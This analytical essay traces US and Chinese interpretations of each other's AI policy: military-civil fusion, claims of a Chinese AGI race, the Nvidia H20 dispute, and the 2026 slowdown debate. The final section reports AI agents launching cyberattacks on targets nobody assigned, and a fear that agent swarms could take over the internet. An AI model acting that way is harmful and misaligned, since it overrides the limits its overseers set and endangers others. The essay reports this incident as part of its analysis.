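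Kania and Laskai read the forceful official language about military-civil fusion as a sign of weakness. In their view, Xi kept demanding progress because years of reform had brought too little. Exhortation from other governments can usefully be read the same way, since leaders seldom campaign for what their officials already do, although a campaign prompted by failure can still succeed.

Chinese experts also thought the United States had the most advanced fusion, and they used the same Chinese term for the American version. They studied how the Pentagon worked with universities and companies to create the internet and GPS. The Chinese military ran competitions modelled on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and opened an office in Shenzhen similar to the Pentagon's outreach unit for technology companies. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons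 from the United States* finds both parallels and differences between the two systems. Officials in Beijing thought they were copying an American success, so Americans who condemned fusion itself looked hypocritical to them.

The misunderstanding affected policy. In May 2020 Trump ordered officials to deny visas to some Chinese students and researchers with links to universities involved in military-civil fusion. The order defined fusion as action to acquire and divert foreign technology. Kania and Laskai objected that this described technology transfer in general and had little to do with the Chinese policy's main aim. Looking for spies only at institutions with a fusion label will bar some harmless students and miss technology that leaves through other companies.

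### The case for the alarmed readings

The alarmed readers were right about the direction of Chinese policy. The State Council did want China to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030, and said so in an authoritative public document. Ministries chose companies to support, and cities raised money. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that China's capabilities now competed at the frontier. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China should master core AI technologies and build hardware and software under its own control. Listening to Schmidt would have prepared a reader for these developments better than dismissing the 2017 plan as a wish list.

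Military-civil fusion also expressed a real intention. In a second article on the myths about fusion, CNAS (2021) called American concerns legitimate because Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. It cited the Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok as an example of overreach, since officials had little evidence that the app harmed national security. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States. Lee (2025) wrote in a US Marine Corps journal article, *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, that the policy had accelerated the modernization of China's armed forces.

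Caution can also be reasonably defended without relying on Pompeo's claim about the law. If Beijing can press any company for help, and outsiders cannot tell which companies it has pressed, an American official may prefer blocking a harmless sale to approving a dangerous one. But companies with no military business then lose their American suppliers and gain a reason to support the self-reliance that Washington fears.

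Better evidence can reduce that uncertainty. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used the Chinese military's procurement documents to argue for restricting its access to American computing power. A procurement request is closer to a costly signal than a slogan about military-civil fusion is, because it names what the military wants and someone has to pay for it. But it does not show that a civilian company delivered the goods or that the military could use them.

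## American claims that China is racing to AGI, 2024 to 2026

Eric Schmidt's 2017 warning was about AI industries in general, but by 2024 many people in Washington were worried specifically about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the country that built it first would gain a lasting advantage. Some people also expected AGI to lead to *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at those tasks. Anyone who accepted these ideas needed to know whether the Chinese government was trying to build AGI first.

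### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defense secretary to give the project a "DX rating". According to AI policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, the rating would put the government first in line for chips, data centre capacity and electrical transformers, but would not let it seize them.

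Congress created the commission in 2000 to investigate how trade with China affects national security. The commission could only advise, so its report committed neither Congress nor the president to anything. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but they were voting on the whole document, which was almost 800 pages long. A foreign reader could still mistake their vote for a decision by the American establishment.

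The commission did offer evidence about Chinese AI in general. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, it judged the two countries "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology. It also noted that China gave AI a central role in its future military strategy and published more AI research articles than the United States. But a country can plan to use AI in its military and publish many papers without trying to build AGI.

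One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of this and wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that AGI came up only a handful of times, always where the commission was recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found technical errors, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, which is a company, as "a closed model". The report's definition of AGI was inconsistent too, because it included systems "as good as" people but also required them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These mistakes suggest that the commission knew little about AI, but they don't show that it was wrong about China, and Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing.

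Ball thought the recommendation read like a late insertion. The report had a detailed chapter on competition in AI and other technologies, but it didn't justify a project that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He guessed that some of the commissioners were proposing it to gauge public reaction. He also doubted that the military uses in the report, such as autonomous drones, depended on the large general-purpose models that an AGI project would presumably build. He wasn't sure the United States would win a race run by governments, since China could build power plants and data centres faster.

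Commissioner Michael Kuiken later confirmed that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues. He told Axios that the United States should expect Chinese progress to surprise it and not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. This argument is more defensible than Helberg's because it doesn't depend on China already racing. Its weakness is that it would justify the same project whatever the Chinese government was doing.

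Early evidence against Helberg's claim came from Steve Hsu, a physicist who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. Hsu met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing, and Lovely reprinted a summary of his impressions. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race and no Chinese Manhattan Project. The people he met expected China to catch up within a few years of any important American breakthrough and then make more money from it. His account is notable because he usually talked up Chinese ambitions. However, it predates DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, which may have made Chinese officials more ambitious.

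Chinese commentators have treated the commission as an opponent. In August 2026 it published a paper on how China was turning data into an economic asset. An article on the Shanghai news site Guancha, *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), called the commission hawkish and accused it of hyping the issue. Kuiken had just led the commission's first delegation to China in seven years and complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted. The article quotes Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing saw the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. That is a fair description, since the commission recommends export controls. These reactions do not show how Chinese officials interpreted the AGI proposal in 2024. Refusing meetings also works against China, because commissioners with few Chinese contacts have to rely more on documents and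 speeches.

### Eddie Wu's road map to superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, gave Americans a much more quotable statement than anything in the commission's report. Alibaba runs online shops, sells cloud computing and develops the Qwen family of AI models. In a speech called "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" at the company's annual technology conference, Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only a beginning. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from what people have written, then acts for them by using tools and writing software, and finally learns directly from the physical world, improves itself and surpasses humans.

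Much of the speech was a sales pitch to customers, developers and investors. Wu predicted that large AI models would become the next operating system and that "tokens", the units of text they process, would be the new electricity. He said Alibaba would supply both, as "the Android of the AI age" and as one of the few companies able to build everything from chips to data centres. His main commitment was to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on AI infrastructure. He set no date for superintelligence and promised no separate sum for research on it.

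The editor introducing an article by the writer Afra in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* notes that Wu was also repeating an earlier pledge, and that Alibaba's share price jumped on the pledge and the growth of its cloud business. The editor found Wu sincere but thought the stock market explained more. In Fearon's terms, the investment was a costly signal, unlike the talk of superintelligence. But the investment mostly signalled that Alibaba expected strong demand for cloud computing, and it would have made sense even for a cloud company with no interest in superintelligence.

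Afra thought the speech marked a real change, because no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized regulators in 2020, the authorities stopped a huge share offering by its sister company Ant, and Chinese executives became wary of grand public visions. Wu presumably judged that officials would tolerate his vision, but inferring that they had ordered or endorsed it would repeat Pipes's mistake with Soviet military journals. Afra had also just spent five weeks among Chinese AI founders and found that they watched Silicon Valley closely, ready to chase its next breakthrough, and that many talked about AGI constantly without believing in it.

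Some Americans read the speech as evidence about the whole country. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarizes an NBC News story with that headline, which used Alibaba's speech to challenge the common view that China cares only about practical applications. The story was a fair correction to that view, but its headline attributed one company's speech to China as a whole. Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), published a week after Wu spoke, went further, saying that DeepSeek's breakthrough and statements like Wu's showed that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". This reads too much into the evidence, since Wu does not speak for the Party and had good commercial reasons to say what he did.

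### What Chinese leaders have asked for

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, offers better evidence from government documents. He argues that China's policy has aimed for AGI since the 2017 plan, which listed theory for "general" AI among its research topics. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that scientists should explore uncharted areas of AI, and in April 2025 he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". That August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy for spreading AI through science, industry, public services and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson sees spreading AI and advancing research as two parts of one strategy, and concludes that the Party leadership now treats AGI as a goal.

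The quotations show that Xi wants China to lead in AI, including in basic research, but they are much weaker evidence about AGI. Johnson calls the capabilities in AI Plus "AGI-adjacent" and acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018. According to Transformer, the AI Plus document never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Afra quotes, found that it also puts relatively little emphasis on frontier AI. The State Council wanted to use AI roughly as it already existed to meet the Party's economic, social and political goals.

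China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which shows that Chinese leaders have some interest in AGI. But this promise is weak compared with the dates and numerical targets that Chinese planners often set for things they urgently want.

Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* puts "general" before "artificial" and translators render it both as "general AI" and as "AGI". *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper the commission published in March 2026, explains that Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI without necessarily comparing it with human intelligence. An American who reads that a Chinese city has announced an "AGI" programme may therefore picture the machine the commission described in 2024, when the city may want better software for its factories. Luong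 also wrote that AI Plus had made widespread adoption the central organizing principle of Chinese AI development. The commission's own staff were now describing a Chinese strategy quite unlike the race in Helberg's remark.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, took a firmer position in testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026. He said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI", and that they want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services (Chan 2026). He pointed to their emphasis on cheap, efficient models, on adoption, and on robots and other physical uses. In the June Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and the researcher Kristy Loke similarly wrote in The Wire China that most of the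 influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was imminent, and that it was unclear whether the top leaders even wanted it.

Evidence of adoption cannot settle the argument, however, because a government would promote AI in factories and hospitals whether or not it also wanted AGI. The distribution of computing power is a better test. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips, so a government racing to AGI would probably gather them in a few places. Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said in 2024 that China could build a giant data centre in about six months and fill it with the chips it was already importing, but had not done so. Transformer found no concerted move to centralize computing power by 2026 either. Such a move would be a credible sign of a race, because it would take scarce chips away from companies that wanted them for other purposes.

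The lack of a known data centre does not prove that China has no AGI programme. The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme even from most of the people who worked in it. But an AGI project that relied on huge numbers of chips would be harder to hide than a laboratory, because it would need a lot of electricity and much of China's limited chip supply.

China's restraint may also reflect a shortage of chips. Luong considers it an open question whether the country prefers adoption or has adapted to American export controls. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Chan. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave his newest model 50 points out of 100 and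 said the main constraint had been limited computing power. Companies like his would probably train larger models if they had more computing power. Chan does say that China is pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program", but for making its own chips. If it succeeds, Chinese leaders will have more freedom to pursue AGI later, whatever their aims today.

### Cities, institutes and companies

Local governments and state-funded institutes have been much more explicit about AGI than the central leadership. In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with support from the city and two national ministries. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to pool computing power from several clouds, pay for research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025.

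Some of these projects look more like industrial promotion than a race to AGI. Johnson describes a general AI competition in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 businesses, and another in Anhui whose winners could receive subsidies if they set up in the province. Local officials were competing for companies and for the leadership's approval, as they had when they announced AI funds after the 2017 plan. Calling a project "general AI" helped them with both, whether or not they believed human-level AI was near.

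Wuhan is a more serious case. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), a CSET study, describes two large projects there. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI", meant to put AI into the city's industries and laboratories. The next year a Peking University group under Zhu set up an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator", which models how millions of people behave. Its developers want the simulator to help officials govern the city, for instance by monitoring population flows, and the AI to learn from what people do.

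Zhu and other prominent Chinese scientists doubt that training ever larger models on text will produce AGI. They think a machine has to act in a real or simulated environment, an approach called *embodiment*. If they are right, putting AI into factories and city services is also AGI research, and Americans who look only for giant data centres will miss it, which is what Hannas and colleagues fear. Their study shows that public institutions in China are working towards AGI and that the National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main research funder, supports some of the work.

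The evidence from Wuhan does not establish a national race to AGI. Hannas and colleagues write that DeepSeek's success confirmed such a race and that the national government shares the goal, but a company's breakthrough can't confirm what a government wants. In September 2024 Wuhan's AI computing centre, which runs the Institute of Automation's main model, had a capacity of 400 petaflops and also served some 300 companies. The institutes developing the work hoped to extend it to the rest of China, but the State Council has not yet decided to do so.

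The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI, and DeepSeek has described it as its aim. An ambitious goal can attract researchers and investors, and some founders surely believe in it. But their funding is modest. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising, including its share listing, at about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. These companies are in a race in the sense that they are trying to keep up with American laboratories, but the Chinese government does not appear to be directing that race towards AGI.

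### Who uses the race claim in Washington

In 2017, long before the commission's report, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a *New Yorker* account cited by Transformer. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

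Since then companies have invoked China in support of very different policies. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the Pentagon, cited the Chinese threat when they called for more military spending on AI. Helberg was advising Palantir's chief executive when he spoke to Reuters. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests for powerful models. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing the bill on the ground that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration, including in its arguments for more data centres and for looser copyright rules on training data.

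The claim that China is racing to AGI can support either side of the argument over chip exports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter export controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Tighter controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also preferred Chinese AI systems to run on American chips.

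The two administrations also meant different things by winning. Transformer reports that concern about reaching AGI first partly drove the Biden administration's chip controls. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", while the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". For many Trump officials, winning meant getting the world to use American technology, and Chan thinks China has a similar aim for its own. A Chinese analyst who took all this talk of a race as a single American plan would overestimate how coordinated it was.

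People who reject the race claim have interests too. Nvidia can sell more chips if Washington worries less about Chinese AGI, and researchers who want the two countries to cooperate on safety have a reason to emphasize Chinese restraint. Chinese officials and companies benefit if Americans believe they only want better factories, because that weakens the case for export controls. Transformer has criticized the race claim even though its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which has promoted it. These interests don't establish what China intends, and many of the people who warn of a race sincerely believe in it.

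David Edelman, a former White House official who joined Chan on the podcast, thinks Americans often use the race to justify policies after the fact. He partly disagrees with Chan because he also sees a real political and economic drive to race in China. He thinks the Chinese government is pursuing the application of AI, while American laboratories are pursuing AGI.

The language also has consequences in China. The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the claim that China is racing to AGI could become self-fulfilling.

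### Signs of change in 2026

As of June 2026, nearly every congressional briefing on AI still mentioned China's goal of leading the world in the field by 2030, according to Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026). But American committees were increasingly worried about dependence on Chinese technology. The US-China Commission had already turned to other priorities in 2025, when its list of recommendations began with a new economic agency, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In November 2026, its main AI proposals concerned chip exports and security reviews for Chinese models in sensitive American uses, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

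Those Chinese models are mostly *open-weight*, so anyone can download and run them. A joint report released that month by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls their distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and money. Luong does describe state support, through subsidies for users and cheap electricity for data centres, but also attributes the low prices partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software. The committee may be right about what Beijing hopes to gain but overestimate how much of the models' spread Beijing planned.

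The House Select Committee on China made a broader claim in November, writing that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack", from chips to finished applications, as quoted in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026), a news agency story on ChinaTechNews.com. This claim is easier to support than the one about AGI, because Xi has openly called for hardware and software under Chinese control.

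Chinese policy was changing too. On 17 July 2026 Xi promised at a conference in Shanghai to promote Chinese open-source models abroad and train thousands of AI workers in developing countries. Yet *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) noted that regulators were reportedly discussing whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models. By November China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier models, according to the commission's *China Bulletin*. Because the government had spent years giving models away, its move to restrict the best ones probably means it now sees them as strategic assets. That makes Chan's comparison with ordinary general-purpose technology somewhat less convincing, but the restrictions would also make sense for a government that has no AGI programme and wants an edge in trade or cyber security.

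China may also be expanding its computing plans. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wanted 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by the end of the decade, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. It also described a DeepSeek plan to install 160,000 Huawei chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. These figures come from a small trade website and need confirmation. The investment would average about $106 billion a year, compared with the $650 billion that Chan says four American companies planned to spend in 2026. If the government reserved a large share of the new capacity for training a few very large models, that would be much better evidence of a state race to AGI than Wu's speech.

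## Howard Lutnick's chip remarks and China's response, 2025

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had much more authority than Jacob Helberg or Eddie Wu, neither of whom could decide his government's AI policy. Lutnick's department licenses chip exports, so Chinese officials had good reason to take him seriously when he explained on television in July 2025 why the United States would again sell an AI chip to China.

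The chip was Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with the Biden administration's export controls by removing some processor cores and slowing the connections between parts of the chip. It still ran trained models well and worked with the Nvidia software that most AI developers use.

According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the US government told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later the government said this requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders that no longer had buyers.

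The restriction lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences, and officials gave several reasons for the change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Huawei already made an equivalent chip. He also called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the two countries had held trade talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). A month earlier he had told Congress that the resulting deal was not a quid pro quo. Lutnick was blunter, telling Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025). He was referring to China's agreement to resume exports of rare earth metals, which are used in magnets, phones and weapons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met President Trump days before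 the announcement.

### Lutnick's American audience

Lutnick gave the interview to CNBC on 15 July, as criticism of the reversal grew in both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, had warned the administration about the H20 in January. On the day of the interview, Moolenaar said he would ask the Commerce Department for an explanation, and Krishnamoorthi called the decision "misguided".

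Lutnick needed to persuade skeptics that the United States was giving away nothing valuable. In June he had told Fox Business that China would not get "our best stuff". On CNBC he ranked the H20 fourth, behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the H100 and the H200. Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's '4th best' AI* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report, has the fullest account of his reasoning. Lutnick said the Chinese could build their own chips, so the United States should stay one step ahead of them and keep them buying. He said "the thinking" was to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted" to American technology.

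In a letter of 18 July, published by his committee, Moolenaar told Lutnick that comparing the H20 with better American chips was "the wrong comparison" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He argued that the H20 should instead be compared with the chips China could make in large numbers, and he thought it was far better than those. He cited the Commerce Department's own estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American companies would install more than 14 million.

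### The Financial Times account

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in the H20, hidden features that would let someone track or disable the chip remotely. Nvidia said there were none. On 9 August a social media account linked to state television published a widely shared article about the supposed back doors. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the authorities had spent several weeks discouraging companies from using the H20.

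On 21 August, the *Financial Times* reported that some senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and that three agencies had responded by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's AI chips. According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips due to 'insulting' Lutnick*, the Cyberspace Administration told large companies such as Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to stop new H20 orders until it had finished a security review. The National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, asked companies to avoid Nvidia chips altogether. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also discouraged purchases. The instructions were informal, so no published order confirmed the reason for them.

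The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed people familiar with the regulators' actions, and an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) described reports of Chinese anger at Lutnick as unconfirmed. Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, but its earlier report makes it likely that the guidance was real. The motive is less certain. An official who blames a trade restriction on an American insult makes China look like the injured party, and may also hope to make American officials speak more carefully.

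One source close to the regulators, quoted by Fudzilla, made the weaker claim that Lutnick's speech gave the agencies "one more reason to intensify" their promotion of Chinese chips. That suggests the effort was already under way.

The word "addicted" may have made the remark more offensive. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* connects it with the Opium Wars, which Chinese historians often treat as the start of a century of humiliation by foreign powers. The connection is plausible, but it comes from the website rather than a Chinese official.

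### Other reasons to refuse the chip

In *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*, the historian Chris Miller wrote that Trump's reversal "looked like a straightforward win for China", yet Beijing hesitated and ordered an investigation. Chinese companies were scrambling to buy the chip. Hurt pride over Lutnick's remarks could explain why their government obstructed these purchases, but so could several policies unrelated to him.

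China was already pursuing self-reliance in AI hardware. In April, Xi Jinping had called for hardware under Chinese control, and Beijing had told data centres to buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the American controls of October 2022 had "turbocharged" this drive. It also argues that the drive was incompatible with the Trump administration's hope of keeping China dependent on American technology. A letter to the *Wall Street Journal* from FDD, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that this hope ignored Communist Party doctrine.

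China's policy of self-reliance does not explain the timing of its response, because the policy was years old and Nvidia had still sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s early in 2025. The April restriction is a better candidate than Lutnick's interview for what changed between April and August. It showed Chinese companies that Washington could cut off their supply within days, and they responded by testing more chips from two Chinese makers, Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia, an American company, also lost billions of dollars because of the restriction, whereas Lutnick made his remarks at no immediate cost to the United States.

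The security concern came partly from another domestic American debate, over whether to track advanced chips. In May, House members Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling. Foster, a physicist, said that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the bill had not advanced. However, Trump's AI Action Plan of July also proposed exploring ways to verify where chips were. When the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia, it cited the lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that the technology was mature.

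The proposal in Congress to require chip tracking was weak evidence about the H20, since Congress would hardly need to require tracking if Nvidia's chips already had it. But worry about future chips was reasonable, because the White House had endorsed the idea. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), China's guidance against using the H20 was strongest for government and national security work. That fits a fear of back doors better than anger at Lutnick, which would have applied to every use of the chip.

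China's Ministry of State Security also published a warning about foreign chips in July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) dates it to 21 July, but Schneider and Zhang's *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?* gives 15 July, the day of Lutnick's interview. If the earlier date is right, the ministry almost certainly wrote the warning before he spoke. Geopolitechs supports part of the *Financial Times* account, however. It reported on the day of the summons that Chinese scepticism about the H20 had risen sharply after Lutnick and Bessent discussed the chip publicly.

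Beijing may also have been bargaining, since seeming indifferent to a fourth-best chip could help it get a better offer and avoid making concessions. Huang said Chinese officials had "requested and urged us to secure licenses" for the H20, but China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Washington had lifted the restriction at China's request. In September, in a week when Trump and Xi were expected to speak by telephone, regulators reportedly told companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. A commentator in Worldcrunch called the decision a demonstration of "the subtle art of negotiation".

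Lutnick's remarks probably angered some officials and helped those who already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But Beijing probably would not have let companies buy the H20 freely even if he had kept quiet.

### Whether Beijing misread him

Chinese leaders who concluded that Washington wanted to keep China dependent on American chips had understood Lutnick correctly. He was describing his department's policy, and others shared his reasoning. Huang argued that selling chips to Chinese companies would discourage them from investing in domestic alternatives. Bessent said that refusing to sell would push customers towards other suppliers.

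Even Moolenaar agreed with Lutnick's aim. In a second letter to him, dated 25 August and published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar wrote that export controls must "continue to ensure China's dependence on U.S. hardware". But he thought the chips were too good. He proposed selling only chips slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, and limiting China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. A Chinese analyst who followed the dispute would have found that both men wanted China to be dependent, and would have been wrong to dismiss Lutnick's interview as television bluster.

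Beijing could still have overestimated how settled the policy was. Bessent had called the H20 "a very upper-end chip" in June, but David Sacks called it "heavily deprecated" in July. In August the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, a deal that had more to do with raising money than with creating dependence. Many in Congress wanted no sales at all. Miller (2025) recalled in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* that at the start of 2025 it had been possible to imagine controls becoming either much tighter or much looser. Keeping China dependent was a real aim, but trade bargaining, revenue and Nvidia's lobbying also shaped the decisions.

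Lutnick seems to have given little thought to his Chinese audience. His policy depended on Chinese companies continuing to buy American chips, but by announcing that the purpose was to make them dependent, he gave their government a reason to stop the purchases. His description of the chip as only the fourth best was meant to reassure Congress, but it also made the offer less attractive in Beijing.

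### Chip sales after the H20

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, one of the three chips that Lutnick had ranked above the H20. According to Asia Times, Chinese regulators then held emergency meetings with large companies and discussed making them justify any purchase over a Chinese alternative. This reaction suggests that Beijing's main objection had not been to being offered inferior chips. According to ThePrint, Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times*, argued that Washington was allowing partial reliance on American chips while withholding the best ones, to weaken China's incentive to become self-sufficient. His description is close to the policy Lutnick had described on CNBC.

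In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to sell H200 chips to China case by case. The chips had to pass through American territory, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff. Chinese customs blocked shipments, and Nvidia stopped making H200s for China by March, according to The Deep Dive's *China Is Building a World Without Nvidia*. On 22 April Lutnick told senators that the Chinese government had not yet let companies buy the chip, and repeated that the United States was "not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance". In May the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the companies did not order any at first.

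Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about half of what it had earned from the H20 in the quarter of the April 2025 restriction. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. The Chinese government seems to have let in enough chips to relieve companies' shortage of computing power without removing the demand for Chinese chips. Its reluctance had lasted for more than a year and extended to a much better chip, which suggests that it was motivated more by self-reliance than by anger over one interview.

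On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the US government had issued new export rules a day earlier, after months of American calls for tighter controls, so US policy may have influenced the decision as much as Chinese policy did.

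## Chinese readings of the American debate over slowing AI, 2026

Chinese officials could treat Howard Lutnick's words as policy because he ran the department that licensed chip exports. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had no such authority, but his essay of 12 September 2026 drew responses from China's Foreign Ministry, state newspapers, scholars and engineers. Amodei wanted leading AI companies to slow down and Washington to do more to hold China back. President Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown the next day. Chinese commentators had to work out what Amodei wanted and whether Americans really disagreed with each other, and many treated these as the same question.

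### A slowdown that keeps the lead

A few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit AI altogether and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak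 for researchers to learn much about the danger from them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

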